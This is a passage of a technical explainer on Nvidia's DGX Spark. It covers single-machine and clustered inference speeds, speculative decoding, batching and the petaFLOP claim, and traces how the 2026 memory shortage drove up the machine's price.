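| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Q4_K_M | 16 | 11.0 | 69% | 64GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8-bit | 34 | 20.5 | 60% | 128GB |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 4 billion | 8-bit | 68 | about 35 | 51% | 128GB |
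| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 4 billion | NVFP4 | 121 | 50.0 | 41% | 128GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | MXFP4 | 171 | 63.7 | 37% | 128GB |

(MXFP4 is another 4-bit format, with one scale factor for every 32 numbers.) The less a model reads per token, the further it falls below its ceiling, because some of the work, such as starting each operation and choosing the next token, takes about the same time however few weights the chip has to fetch. A few milliseconds of this work hardly matter to a model that needs 90 milliseconds per token, but they greatly slow one that could otherwise finish in 6. The tests also used different programs, which account for some of the spread.

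Nvidia has published its own figures for the 64GB version. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* gives 73.4 tokens per second for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with Nvidia's DSpark feature turned off. If Lightning read all of its roughly 19GB for each token, it could not exceed 14 tokens per second, so it must read only a fraction of its 30 billion parameters each time. On this evidence, an owner can run Qwen3.8-27B at 11 tokens per second or the somewhat larger Lightning at nearly seven times that speed, though Qwen may well do better work.

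Speed depends so heavily on active parameters that a much larger model can be faster than a small one. In *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark*, a user on Nvidia's forum reached 23.45 tokens per second with a model of 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The user ran it with drafting on a nightly test build of vLLM, and the speed stayed steady up to 100,000 tokens of context. It dropped only to 23.20 with a chat interface and an agent program running alongside. The 64GB version is no slower, but a model of this size doesn't fit in its memory, so its owners can't run the large mixture-of-experts models that suit this hardware unusually well.

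### Drafting several tokens at once

Decode leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle, and speculative decoding puts some of that capacity to use. A small, fast draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the predictions that come before the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. NVIDIA describes multi-token prediction as a form of this technique, and some models have a drafting module built in. In its standard form, speculative decoding doesn't lower text quality, because the large model discards any prediction that fails its check.

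How much this gains depends on how often the guesses are right. With four drafted tokens on a coding task, tgmerritt found that Gemma 4 accepted the first guess 91% of the time. If it accepted that one, it accepted the second 90% of the time, then the third 89% and the fourth 85%. The average yield of one pass is therefore

1 + 0.91 + (0.91 × 0.90) + (0.91 × 0.90 × 0.89) + (0.91 × 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.85) ≈ 4.1 tokens

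The speed, however, rose by a factor of 2.2, from about 35 tokens per second to 75.7. Drafting takes time too, and in a mixture-of-experts model the tokens being checked use different experts, so the chip reads more weights in each pass than it would for one token. Prose is less predictable than code, so the model accepted about half of the drafted tokens, which lowered the yield to 3 tokens per pass.

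A dense model should gain more from multi-token prediction than a mixture-of-experts model, because it reads all of its weights whether it is checking one token or five. Nvidia's results suggest this too, though they were measured on an RTX 5090 graphics card rather than the Spark. Multi-token prediction and other changes to llama.cpp doubled the speed of Qwen's dense 27B models but made the 35B mixture-of-experts models only 1.6 times as fast.

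In a tutorial, OpenZeka reports running Qwen3.8-27B at 48 tokens per second on one DGX Spark, probably a 128GB unit, with the model in NVFP4, the serving program SGLang and a draft model called DFlash2. That is well over the ceiling of 18 tokens per second, so each pass must yield at least 2.7 tokens on average. Such demonstrations tend to use text that a draft model predicts well, so other text may run slower. Still, anyone can follow the tutorial to check the result, and even half the gain would make the machine feel noticeably faster.

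In Nvidia's own tests on the 64GB version, DSpark raised Lightning's speed on HumanEval, a coding test, from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens per second, or 73%. On two sets from SpeedBench, the gains were 48% and 45%. DSpark added no more than 2.1 milliseconds to the median wait for the first token in these tests. A bigger gain on code is typical of speculative decoding, and DSpark is probably a version of it.

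### Serving several requests together

Batching also uses the idle arithmetic units. If eight requests arrive together, the chip can read a layer's weights once and use them to compute the next token of all eight answers. Each user may get text a little more slowly, but the machine produces much more text in total.

With eight simultaneous requests, StorageReview's 64GB Dell generated 35.3 tokens per second in total, 3.2 times as many as with one. Each request received 4.4 per second, which is slower than most people would want to read but usable for agents working in the background. The total would have been 88 if each request had run as fast as one alone. However, the requests share the weights but not their caches, and eight caches of this length add more than 4GB to what the chip reads for each round of tokens. Eight prompts also need eight times as much prefill, and batching saves little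 time there because one prompt already keeps the processor busy.

Smaller models and larger batches can gain more. By Dell's figures, Llama 3.1 8B produces 20.5 tokens per second for one request and 368 in total for a batch of 32, about 18 times as many. Each request in the batch still gets 11.5 tokens per second.

Batching also changes how much speed quantization adds. The forum test *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm* ran 16 requests at once under vLLM 0.27.1 and found the mixed 4-bit and 8-bit file 30 to 34% faster than the 8-bit one. The difference held for long prompts with short answers (8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out), for the reverse, and for 1,000 tokens each way. An owner who chooses 8 bits to avoid rounding errors therefore gives up about a quarter of the speed. A single user would probably lose more, because the size of the weights affects speed most when each read of them serves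 only one request.

Batching helps a small office, or one developer whose agent splits a job among several subagents, but not a household where only one person is typing questions. Batching and drafting both use the same spare arithmetic capacity, so their gains don't simply multiply.

### What "1 petaFLOP" means

Nvidia's most prominent figure for the DGX Spark, 1 petaFLOP, has drawn much suspicion. A footnote in NVIDIA's *DGX Spark datasheet* (2025) describes it as theoretical 4-bit performance "using the sparsity feature". This feature, 2:4 sparsity, requires two of every four weights to be zero. The chip skips the zeros and finishes in half the time, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. Without sparsity, the specification is half a petaFLOP, or 500 trillion operations per second.

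The chip does reach both numbers. *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, another post on Nvidia's forum, reports about 511 trillion operations per second on ordinary 4-bit numbers and 1,014 to 1,022 trillion with sparsity, measured with a small program written to test the peak. Each is about 2% above the specification. But to run this fast, a program has to use a particular instruction that packs the 4-bit numbers tightly. Another instruction, which programmers often start from, pads each number to a full byte and runs at exactly half the speed. That may explain some of the disappointing results earlier testers reported.

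So the claim is accurate but of little use to a buyer. Few language models have weights with zeros in the required pattern, and forcing half the weights to zero after training can damage a model. In practice, that leaves half a petaFLOP, and only for work done entirely in 4 bits. The 8-bit prefill speeds on Dell's page correspond to roughly an eighth of the advertised figure. Decoding for a single user uses almost none of the machine's computing capacity.

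### How much software has changed the numbers

LMSYS warned in October 2025 that its results might soon be out of date because software for the DGX Spark was still at an early stage. In January 2026, Nvidia said updates to llama.cpp had made mixture-of-experts models 35% faster on average. Around the Computex trade show in mid-2026, it reported a 2.6-fold speedup for Qwen3.6-35B under vLLM. The speedup came from new NVFP4 files and changes to vLLM, including support for CUDA Graphs with multi-token prediction. CUDA Graphs let the processor submit a long series of operations in one go, which cuts the fixed delays that slow models with few active parameters. The baseline was an earlier set of files from Unsloth, so part of the speedup reflects how poorly those files ran on the GB10.

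In October 2026 Nvidia announced another round of speed-ups. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports a 30% gain for the DGX Spark running Qwen3.8-27B. The article's headline gives 40% for DGX Spark systems, but that figure is for a different model on the RTX PRO 6000 graphics card.

These gains apply to different models and programs, so an owner can't multiply them together. Without drafting, better programming can speed up a dense model only so much. Qwen3.8-27B ran at 11.0 tokens per second against a ceiling of about 15.5 in the same test, so it could become at most about 40% faster in that format. Any further gain has to come from drafting or a smaller file. Models with few active parameters have more to gain, since they ran at around half of their ceilings or less in tgmerritt's tests.

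## Linking two or more machines

Nvidia presents the 64GB DGX Spark as a machine that owners can expand by adding a second when memory runs short. Its product page lists two linked machines as 128GB and four as 256GB. A pair doesn't work like one computer with 128GB, though, because each machine keeps its own memory and operating system, and the two connect only through a network cable that is much slower than local memory.

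Adding a second machine makes it possible to run models that are slightly too large for one 64GB machine. The table is based on the assumptions that programs can use about 62GB on each machine, that 10GB of this goes to the system, working space and a modest cache, and that models take 5 bits per parameter.

| Linked 64GB machines | Total memory | Room for weights | Largest model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
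| 1 | 64GB | 52GB | 83 billion parameters | Qwen3.8-27B (20.6GB) |
| 2 | 128GB | 104GB | 166 billion | Laguna S 2.1 (about 74GB) |
| 4 | 256GB | 208GB | 333 billion | Inkling-Small (about 173GB) |

A single 128GB machine would have about 120GB for weights, because it runs only one operating system. It costs about $7,000, compared with about $10,000 for a pair of 64GB machines. The pair is faster because it has two graphics processors, each reading from its own memory.

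### The ports and the cable

The cable connects the machines' ConnectX-7 network ports. NVIDIA rules out a wireless link in its clustering guide because it would be too slow. The approved cables are 40 or 50 centimetres long, so the machines must sit side by side or in a stack.

The DGX Spark has two ports of 200 gigabits per second each, but according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Cluster Review*, the adapter's connection to the rest of the computer limits them to a combined 200. A single cable can therefore connect two machines at full speed. The second port can connect another machine or fast external storage.

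Network speeds count bits and memory speeds count bytes, so the link carries

200 ÷ 8 = 25GB/s

Local memory, at 273GB/s, is 11 times as fast as the link between machines. Generating text would be very slow if one machine had to fetch weights from the other for every token, so the software leaves the weights where they are and sends only the results of calculations.

### How two machines share a layer

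The usual way to speed up a single conversation is tensor parallelism, which gives each machine part of every layer. A layer multiplies a list of numbers, which represents the current token, by large tables of weights. In simplified form, one block of a layer calculates

y = B × f(A × x)

Here x is the list that goes in, A and B are tables of weights, and f is a simple function that works on each number separately. The software cuts A into a top half, A₁, and a bottom half, A₂. It cuts B into a left half, B₁, and a right half, B₂. The same result then comes from a sum:

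y = B₁ × f(A₁ × x) + B₂ × f(A₂ × x)

The first machine holds A₁ and B₁ and computes the first term, while the second computes the other. They then swap terms and add them, an operation called an all-reduce. Both then have y and can start on the next block. Attention divides in a similar way, with each machine taking half of the heads and storing their KV cache.

Each machine reads only half of the weights for each token. Together they read at 546GB/s, which raises the limit that memory bandwidth puts on decode speed. But the machines must communicate constantly, and neither can continue until each exchange is finished. StorageReview counts two exchanges per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 for every token, and Qwen3.8-27B, with 64 layers, needs about 128.

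### Why delay matters as well as bandwidth

The messages are tiny while the model is writing. For a model of this size, each partial result is a list of roughly 5,000 numbers, or 10 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number. Sending it at 25GB/s takes 0.4 microseconds (millionths of a second). All 128 exchanges take about 0.05 milliseconds, while one machine needs more than 80 milliseconds to produce a token, so the link's bandwidth alone would hardly slow the pair.

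But every exchange also has a fixed delay, because the graphics processor has to hand over the data, the adapter has to send it, and the other machine has to detect its arrival. *Why 273 GB/s?*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, gives an example with 90 calls of 120 microseconds each, or 10.8 milliseconds per token. That delay would cap the speed at 92 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time.

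A user test in the *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report* supports this. Four linked machines ran Qwen3.5-397B, first with 200-gigabit links and then with 100-gigabit ones. Halving the bandwidth lowered the speed from 25.21 to 24.78 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, and the speed changed by no more than about 3% at any prompt length tested.

The software that handles the messages makes a much bigger difference. The ConnectX-7 supports RDMA, in which the adapter copies data directly from one machine's memory to the other's. Without it, the main processor handles every message as ordinary network traffic. In *GLM-4.7-FP8 on 4× DGX Spark via SGLang*, a forum user got 9.8 tokens per second from four machines after most of a day of tuning, then found RDMA was off. Turning it on raised the speed to 25.1.

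The mistake of running a cluster without RDMA is hard to spot. *Two multi-node DGX Spark wins* describes a four-machine cluster whose graphics processors appeared 100% busy but were waiting for the main processor, which could move only about 2GB/s over ordinary networking. RDMA roughly doubled the cluster's output.

Bandwidth matters more during prefill, because the machines exchange results for the whole prompt at once. For an 8,192-token prompt, each message is about 82 megabytes and takes 3.3 milliseconds to send. The 128 exchanges would add about 0.4 seconds to a prefill that two machines could otherwise finish in about 2 seconds.

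### Nvidia's claim of 1.7 times the speed

Nvidia claims that two 64GB machines run Qwen3.8-27B up to 1.7 times as fast as one. The model fits easily on a single machine, so the gain comes from both machines reading the weights at the same time. Nvidia reports about 12 tokens per second for one machine, so two would reach up to about 20.

The gain falls short of two because linking the machines halves only part of the work:

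time for two machines ≈ time for one ÷ 2 + exchanges and other work they can't split

At 12 tokens per second, one machine takes 83 milliseconds per token. Two machines would take 42 milliseconds if they halved that time exactly, but with a speed-up of 1.7 they take 49. The extra 7 milliseconds go to the 128 exchanges between the machines and to small jobs that a second machine doesn't shorten, such as starting each operation.

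Openzeka (2026) measured slightly more than Nvidia claims. The company distributes Nvidia's products in Turkey, so it has a stake in the results, but it published them in full, along with its settings. It ran Qwen3.6-27B in NVFP4 on one, two and four 128GB machines, with prompts and answers of about 128 tokens each.

| Machines | Tokens per second, one request | Speed-up | Speed-up with 64 requests |
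|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 22.57 | 1.79 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 33.11 | 2.62 | 1.69 |

In the two-machine test, each token took 4.5 milliseconds longer than half the single-machine time, or at most 35 microseconds for each of 128 exchanges. With four machines, this rises to about 75 microseconds per exchange because more machines have to wait for one another. The first token took 233 milliseconds on one machine, 149 on two, and 164 on four. With such a short prompt, going from two machines to four added more communication time than it saved in computation.

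StorageReview provides better evidence, since it has no machines to sell. It tested pairs of 128GB machines from Dell, Gigabyte and HP. Running Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per parameter with tensor parallelism, a pair generated 23.2 tokens per second for one request. Ordinary decoding on a single machine is limited to 17 tokens per second, because it has to read 16GB of weights at 273GB/s for each token, so the pair does combine the two machines' memory bandwidth.

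StorageReview also ran the model with pipeline parallelism, which puts the first half of the layers on one machine and the second half on the other. With only one request, the machines take turns, so the speed is a rough estimate of a single machine's. StorageReview measured 13.4 tokens per second. Tensor parallelism was 1.73 times as fast, so Nvidia's figure of 1.7 looks realistic.

The gain was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, which went from 28.79 to 39.55 tokens per second, or 1.37 times as fast. It reads only about 5 billion parameters per token, so splitting the reading saves less time, while the delay each time the machines exchange data stays the same. This matters to owners of the 64GB version because most of the models they would buy a second machine for are mixture-of-experts models, and the 1.7-times gain was for a dense model they can already run on one.

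Morishige (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *I tried connecting two DGX Sparks together to test distributed inference*. Mixture-of-experts models of 143 to 168GB ran at practical speeds on two 128GB machines, but Morishige had hoped for a larger speed-up and decided that the main benefit was being able to run the models at all.

### When several people share the machines

Tensor parallelism is less useful when many requests arrive together. Pipeline parallelism needs only one handover per token, and with enough requests, both machines stay busy by working on different requests. In StorageReview's test with equally long prompts and answers, gpt-oss-120b produced a total of 555 tokens per second across 128 requests with pipeline parallelism, and 252 with tensor parallelism. For Llama 3.1 8B, tensor parallelism was faster up to 32 requests and slower only at 64 and 128.

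An owner can also leave the machines unlinked and run a complete copy of the model on each. Openzeka recommends this for large batches of work and calculates that four separate machines produce 2.4 times as many tokens as four linked ones. However, it compares separate machines handling 256 requests in total with linked ones handling 64. With 64 requests in both cases, Openzeka's measurements imply about 581 tokens per second for the separate machines and 508 for the linked ones, an advantage of only 14%.

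By the same calculation, linking two machines is better than running them separately at any load a small office is likely to produce. With 16 requests, two linked machines generate about 239 tokens per second, and two separate ones generate about 173. The two setups are equally fast at around 64 requests. These figures are for short prompts, so an office whose agents read long documents might see a different result.

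Keeping the machines separate still has practical advantages. If one fails, the other keeps running, whereas a model split across both stops if either machine fails. The owner can also run a different model on each, such as Qwen3.8-27B on one and a faster mixture-of-experts model on the other.

### What Nvidia got from eight machines

At its GTC Berlin conference in October 2026, Nvidia announced official support for clusters of eight machines. In the accompanying post, Nvidia reports that Qwen3.8-27B went from roughly 12 tokens per second on one machine to 52 on eight. It gives the speed-up as 4.43 times with RoCEnante, its new software for exchanging results between machines, and 3.05 times without it.

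By the formula above, eight machines would need about 10 milliseconds per token if they lost no time. Without RoCEnante, each token takes about 27 milliseconds, 17 of which go to exchanges and other work that isn't split among the machines. RoCEnante cuts the total to about 19 milliseconds and the lost time by around half, to about 8. Eight machines still deliver little more than half of the ideal speed-up.

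Nvidia says it designed RoCEnante for small messages, few simultaneous requests and a modest number of machines. *Beyond NCCL*, a paper from the PSSG research group at the University of Maryland, describes how software for larger systems can address the same problem. A common method passes data around a ring, which takes 14 steps for eight machines. The group's NVRAR software uses a recursive method that takes three steps, in which machines exchange results in pairs and then with partners from other pairs. When messages are small, the number of steps matters more than the amount of data.

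In July 2026, Openzeka predicted that going from four to eight machines would add little or nothing. Without the new RoCEnante software, that was nearly right, since Nvidia's 3.05 for eight machines is only 16% above Openzeka's 2.62 for four. The software makes the gain much larger, though Nvidia measured this itself and the two tests used slightly different models.

Nvidia also ran the full GLM 5.3 on the eight machines:

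| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 |
| 4 | 21 | 51 |
| 8 | 18 | 67 |

The totals are lower than the number of users times the speed each one gets, probably because they include time some users spend waiting for the cluster to read their prompts. The cluster reads 1,600 tokens per second however many people are using it, so an 8,000-token prompt takes 5 seconds for one user. The results also depend on multi-token prediction, which drafts three tokens at a time, so text that is hard to predict will come out more slowly. GLM 5.3 Flash, a related model, reached about 80 tokens per second.

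StorageReview had been much more skeptical of large clusters, writing in its review that published experiments could drop to single-digit tokens per second per user with models big enough to justify the hardware. It called two machines the sensible limit for serving people. Nvidia's 31 tokens per second is well above those speeds, and so is the result of about 70 tokens per second for one request that a forum user reported in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (official FP8) on 4× DGX Spark*. That user ran a modified version of vLLM and had to fix several network settings by hand, so an ordinary owner shouldn't expect the same speed straight away.

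### What carries over to the 64GB version

All eight of Nvidia's machines had 128GB. The results for Qwen3.8-27B should still apply to the 64GB version, because it has the same chip and network ports and runs this model at almost the same speed on its own.

The results for GLM 5.3 don't apply to 64GB machines. Split across eight of them, its 470GB of weights take up 59GB on each, which leaves only about 3GB of the usable 62GB for the operating system, the cache and working space. Nvidia says the full model wouldn't start on four 128GB machines, which have the same 512GB in total and lose less of it to operating systems because they run half as many.

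The third result comes from training. Eight machines trained nanochat, a small chat model, from scratch 7.79 times as fast as one:

7.79 ÷ 8 = 97.4%

Training scales much better than decoding because the machines communicate less often. For small models, each machine usually has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. The machines combine their gradients only at the end of each step, after processing thousands of tokens. NVIDIA made the same point about inference in March 2026, saying that speed can rise in proportion to the number of machines when each works mostly alone and they combine their results once at the end.

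If Nvidia trained nanochat this way, 64GB machines should scale about as well. But each machine would have to hold the whole model, so full training would still be limited to about 3 billion parameters, no matter how many machines the owner adds. Larger models would have to be split across the machines, which would then communicate much more.

Nvidia's post also describes NeMo Switchyard, which divides a cluster between a large and a small model and routes each request to one of them. On a test of tool use, it matched the quality of Qwen alone while raising total output up to threefold when most requests went to the smaller model. Two 64GB machines could in principle work the same way, with one model on each and little traffic between them.

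### What Cluster Assistant does

Cluster Assistant, part of NVIDIA Sync, could link two to four machines when NVIDIA introduced it in June 2026. After the owner plugs in the cables, Cluster Assistant configures the network and manages the machines as a group.

Cluster Assistant saves owners several manual steps. In a guide to vLLM, NVIDIA tells owners who don't use Cluster Assistant to configure the network themselves, set up SSH so that the machines can log in to each other without a password, and check that the machines can communicate. The script for one of these steps fails if a particular folder doesn't exist yet.

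Cluster Assistant doesn't split the model across the machines. To do that, the owner needs a program such as vLLM, started with the right number of machines. In Nvidia's guide, the owner also downloads the full model to every machine, although each loads only its share into memory. If two machines with 1TB drives run the same models, they can therefore store no more of them than one machine could.

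### How many machines can an owner link?

Nvidia has given several limits on how many machines can be linked, partly because it has raised the limit over time and partly because the limit depends on whether the owner has a network switch, a box that connects all the machines to one another.

| Date in 2026 | Where Nvidia gives the limit | Without a switch | With a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Developer blog | 3 | 4 |
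| June | Release notes for Cluster Assistant | 3 | 4 |
| October | Eight-machine announcement | 4 | 8 |
| November | HPC Developer Kit | 4 | not needed |
| Late November | Product page | 3 | 4 |

Before March, the official limit was two linked machines. StorageReview says Nvidia showed a four-machine version because users had asked for one. The June limits appear in release notes that a forum user quotes in *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B (2-bit GGUF) across 2× DGX Spark via llama.cpp RPC*.

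Three was a natural limit without a switch because each machine has two ports, enough for a cable to each of the other two. In a ring of four, each machine connects to its two neighbors but not to the one opposite, so messages between opposite machines have to pass through a neighbor, or the software has to avoid sending them.

Users built such rings before Nvidia sold one. The forum post *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s* describes a four-machine ring that used custom software for the connections and ran GLM 5.2 at around 20 tokens per second. Larger rings are harder to get working. In *6-Node DGX Spark Ring Topology*, neighboring machines could exchange data, but Nvidia's communication library failed between machines that weren't next to each other.

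Nvidia launched its own four-machine ring, the HPC Developer Kit, at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago in November. According to TMTPost's *英伟达推出DGX Spark开发者套件，四节点可跑7000亿参数模型* (2026), the kit has 512GB of memory and 20TB of storage, so it uses 128GB machines. It can run models of up to 700 billion parameters in NVFP4, such as DeepSeek V4.1. Sellers include Acer, Asus, Dell, Lenovo and HP. Nvidia intends the kit for researchers who want to develop programs locally before running them on a supercomputer, but at launch the company had not yet published the installation guide for its scientific software.

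In late November, a week after the kit went on sale, the product page still listed the older limits for the 64GB version: clusters of two or four machines, with a switch required for four. Both versions have the same ports, so a switchless ring of 64GB machines should be possible, but a buyer who wants Nvidia's support should check first. Cluster Assistant is also behind the hardware, though Nvidia promised it would support eight machines by the end of 2026.

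If the machines connect through a switch, Nvidia asks that it have at least four fast QSFP56-DD ports and support RoCE v2, the form of RDMA that works over Ethernet. The builder of the eight-machine cluster used a MikroTik switch with only two 400-gigabit ports and split each into four 100-gigabit connections. The test above suggests that this reduces decode speed only slightly.

Nvidia also recommends linking machines in powers of two, which makes models easier to split evenly. Qwen3.8-27B's attention layers, for example, have four KV heads, which two or four machines can share equally but three can't. A third machine does add memory, and Nvidia suggests groups of three for fine-tuning and small training jobs. But an owner who wants faster answers from one model will usually have to go from two machines to four.

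## The memory shortage and the price of the DGX Spark

In October 2025, a DGX Spark with 128GB of memory cost $3,999. A year later the same machine cost about $7,000, and a 64GB version cost $4,999. The GB10 chip had not changed, but memory had become several times more expensive because orders from AI data centres exceeded what manufacturers could produce.

### How AI data centres use up memory

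Computers and phones keep the data they are working on in DRAM, a type of memory chip. PCs and servers use a kind of DRAM called DDR5, while phones, many laptops and the DGX Spark use another called LPDDR5X. The AI chips in data centres mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor. HBM has a much wider connection than ordinary memory and delivers data much faster.

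Demand for HBM has grown faster than its makers expected. In December 2025, Micron, an American memory maker, forecast that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028. It had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. By June, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*, Micron expected the market to pass $100 billion in 2027, a year earlier than it had forecast.

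Factories make all these kinds of memory on silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold hundreds of chips. A factory can process only so many wafers a month. Micron estimates that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). Part of the reason is that an HBM chip is 35 to 45% larger than a comparable DRAM chip, according to Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026*. Stacking probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, because one faulty chip or connection can ruin a whole stack.

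Suppose a manufacturer uses 100 wafers a month for ordinary memory and switches 10 of them to HBM. Those 10 now produce only a third as many gigabytes:

90 + 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 93

Total output falls by about 7% and the supply of ordinary memory by 10%, even though the factory is as busy as before.

Gavois (2026) writes in *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go* that the main DRAM makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, are all shifting production towards HBM because it is more profitable. HBM was certainly more profitable in 2025. In the second quarter of that year, HBM3e, the leading generation at the time, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, according to I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*. HBM needs three times the wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so at four times the price, a wafer of HBM brought in about a third more than a wafer of DDR5.

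Since then, the price gap between HBM and ordinary memory has narrowed. In December 2025 the Taiwanese market researcher TrendForce (2025) expected HBM3e to cost only one to two times as much as server DDR5 by the end of 2026, and reported that some makers were moving capacity back to DDR5. Even if HBM cost twice as much as DDR5, a wafer of it would bring in a third less than a wafer of DDR5.

HBM helped start the shortage, but it continued because data centres need ordinary memory too. AI agents run many of their programs on general-purpose servers, and cloud companies have been ordering more memory for those servers. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) said data centres would for the first time account for more than half of the industry's demand for memory and storage in 2026.

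LPDDR5X is scarce even though phone makers are building fewer phones. 蘇 (2026) explains in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that memory makers keep moving capacity from phones to servers. Phone makers have responded much as Nvidia did, by selling models with less memory. TrendForce (2026) reports that mid-range phones are going back to 8GB and that 12GB is replacing 16GB in many expensive ones. It expects the average phone made in 2026 to have 8.5GB, so one 128GB DGX Spark uses as much memory as about 15 phones.

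### Contract prices since 2025

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they typically negotiate with manufacturers every quarter. The table shows TrendForce's forecasts of how much these prices will change for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, and the total change if every forecast is correct.

| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price compared with late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% | 1.9–2.0 times |
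| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% | 3.0–3.2 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | 3.4–3.8 times |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | 3.7–4.3 times |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% | 3.9–4.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% | 4.0–5.1 times |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% | 4.0–5.4 times |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% | 4.0–5.6 times |

The 2026 forecasts come from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) and *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The 2027 forecasts come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*.

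Sales figures from Counterpoint, another research company, suggest that the 2026 forecasts were about right. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high:

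4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5

This figure includes HBM and the price rises of late 2025, so it should be somewhat higher than the 3.4 to 3.8 in the table.

Dollar prices are harder to find, especially for LPDDR5X. Wccftech cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that LPDDR5, the family that includes LPDDR5X, had tripled in price since the first quarter of 2025 to about $10 per gigabyte, which implies a starting price of about $3.30. Wccftech then used a TrendForce forecast for the second quarter of 2026 to calculate a price of $19 to $20, and it reported long-term agreements at up to $21. In May, TrendForce forecast a somewhat smaller rise for LPDDR5X, of 78 to 83%, which would bring the price to about $18.

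If LPDDR5X prices rose as much as those of other DRAM in the third quarter and by 0% to 15% in the fourth, it now costs about $20 to $25 per gigabyte. The low end allows for flat prices in the fourth quarter, which TrendForce (2026) considers possible for some phone memory. The estimate is rough because it starts from a single dollar figure and is based on what phone makers pay, which may differ from what Nvidia pays.

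### How long the shortage may last

TrendForce expects prices to keep rising in 2027, but more slowly. Its four quarterly forecasts add up to an increase of 8 to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to settle around the middle of 2027, though at a very high level.

Micron expects the shortage to get worse. In June, it blamed the shortage on AI demand and limits on how fast the industry can add factories (Li, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*, 2026). Around the start of October, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, predicted "greater tightness in the industry in 2027 and in 2028 versus 2026" (Slashdot, *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit*, 2026). Micron had already sold most of its 2027 capacity. It expects shipments of DRAM and flash storage to grow by somewhat more than 20% in each of the next two years, with HBM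 growing faster than conventional DRAM. New factories are on the way but will take years to produce chips.

Micron benefits when customers expect a shortage, because they become more willing to sign long-term contracts at high prices. By June it had signed $100 billion worth of these contracts. But the contracts show that large buyers take the risk seriously enough to commit money.

The forecasts depend on cloud companies continuing to pay. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) predicts that the largest cloud companies will increase their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that memory and storage will rise from 47% of that spending to 68%. Their memory bill would then more than double:

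1.5 × 68 ÷ 47 ≈ 2.2

They would also have to spend about 9% less on everything else, from buildings to processors. That seems inconsistent with a building boom, since a data centre can't use extra memory without processors. If cloud companies refuse to pay, the shortage could ease sooner than Micron expects. New factories in China could also lower prices. EconoTimes reports that most of the capacity planned there should be available within two years.

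### From $3,999 to $6,995

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia promised a starting price of $3,000 when it first showed the DGX Spark in January 2025. The machine went on sale for $3,999, and Nvidia has since raised the list price of the 128GB version twice.

| Date | Nvidia's list price | Prices elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $3,999 | partners set their own prices |
| February 2026 | $4,699 | still $3,999 in some shops |
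| September 2026 | $4,699 | near $3,999 in some shops, about $5,700 for partners' machines |
| October 2026 | $6,995 | $5,999 to about $8,000 on Nvidia's site, all sold out |

Nvidia announced the first increase on its developer forum. Its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes the increase to "industry wide memory supply constraints" and says the hardware stayed the same. The new price applied in every region, but Nvidia honored the old one for existing orders. Nvidia warned that shops such as Amazon and Micro Center might take longer to change their prices, and referred questions about partners' machines to the partners.

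Shops were slow to raise their prices. According to Funk, a buyer could still find a DGX Spark for close to $3,999 in September, seven months after Nvidia had raised the list price to $4,699. The price at those shops then rose by about $3,000 in a few weeks, although Nvidia's list price rose by $2,296.

Some reports give the new list price as $6,950 and others as $6,995. The higher figure is more likely, because Funk states it exactly and it is closer to the 75% rise since launch that Gavois reports. A price of $6,950 would be a 74% rise. Gavois's figure is only weak support, though, because it may be based on a rounded price of $7,000. The $45 difference doesn't affect the conclusions below.

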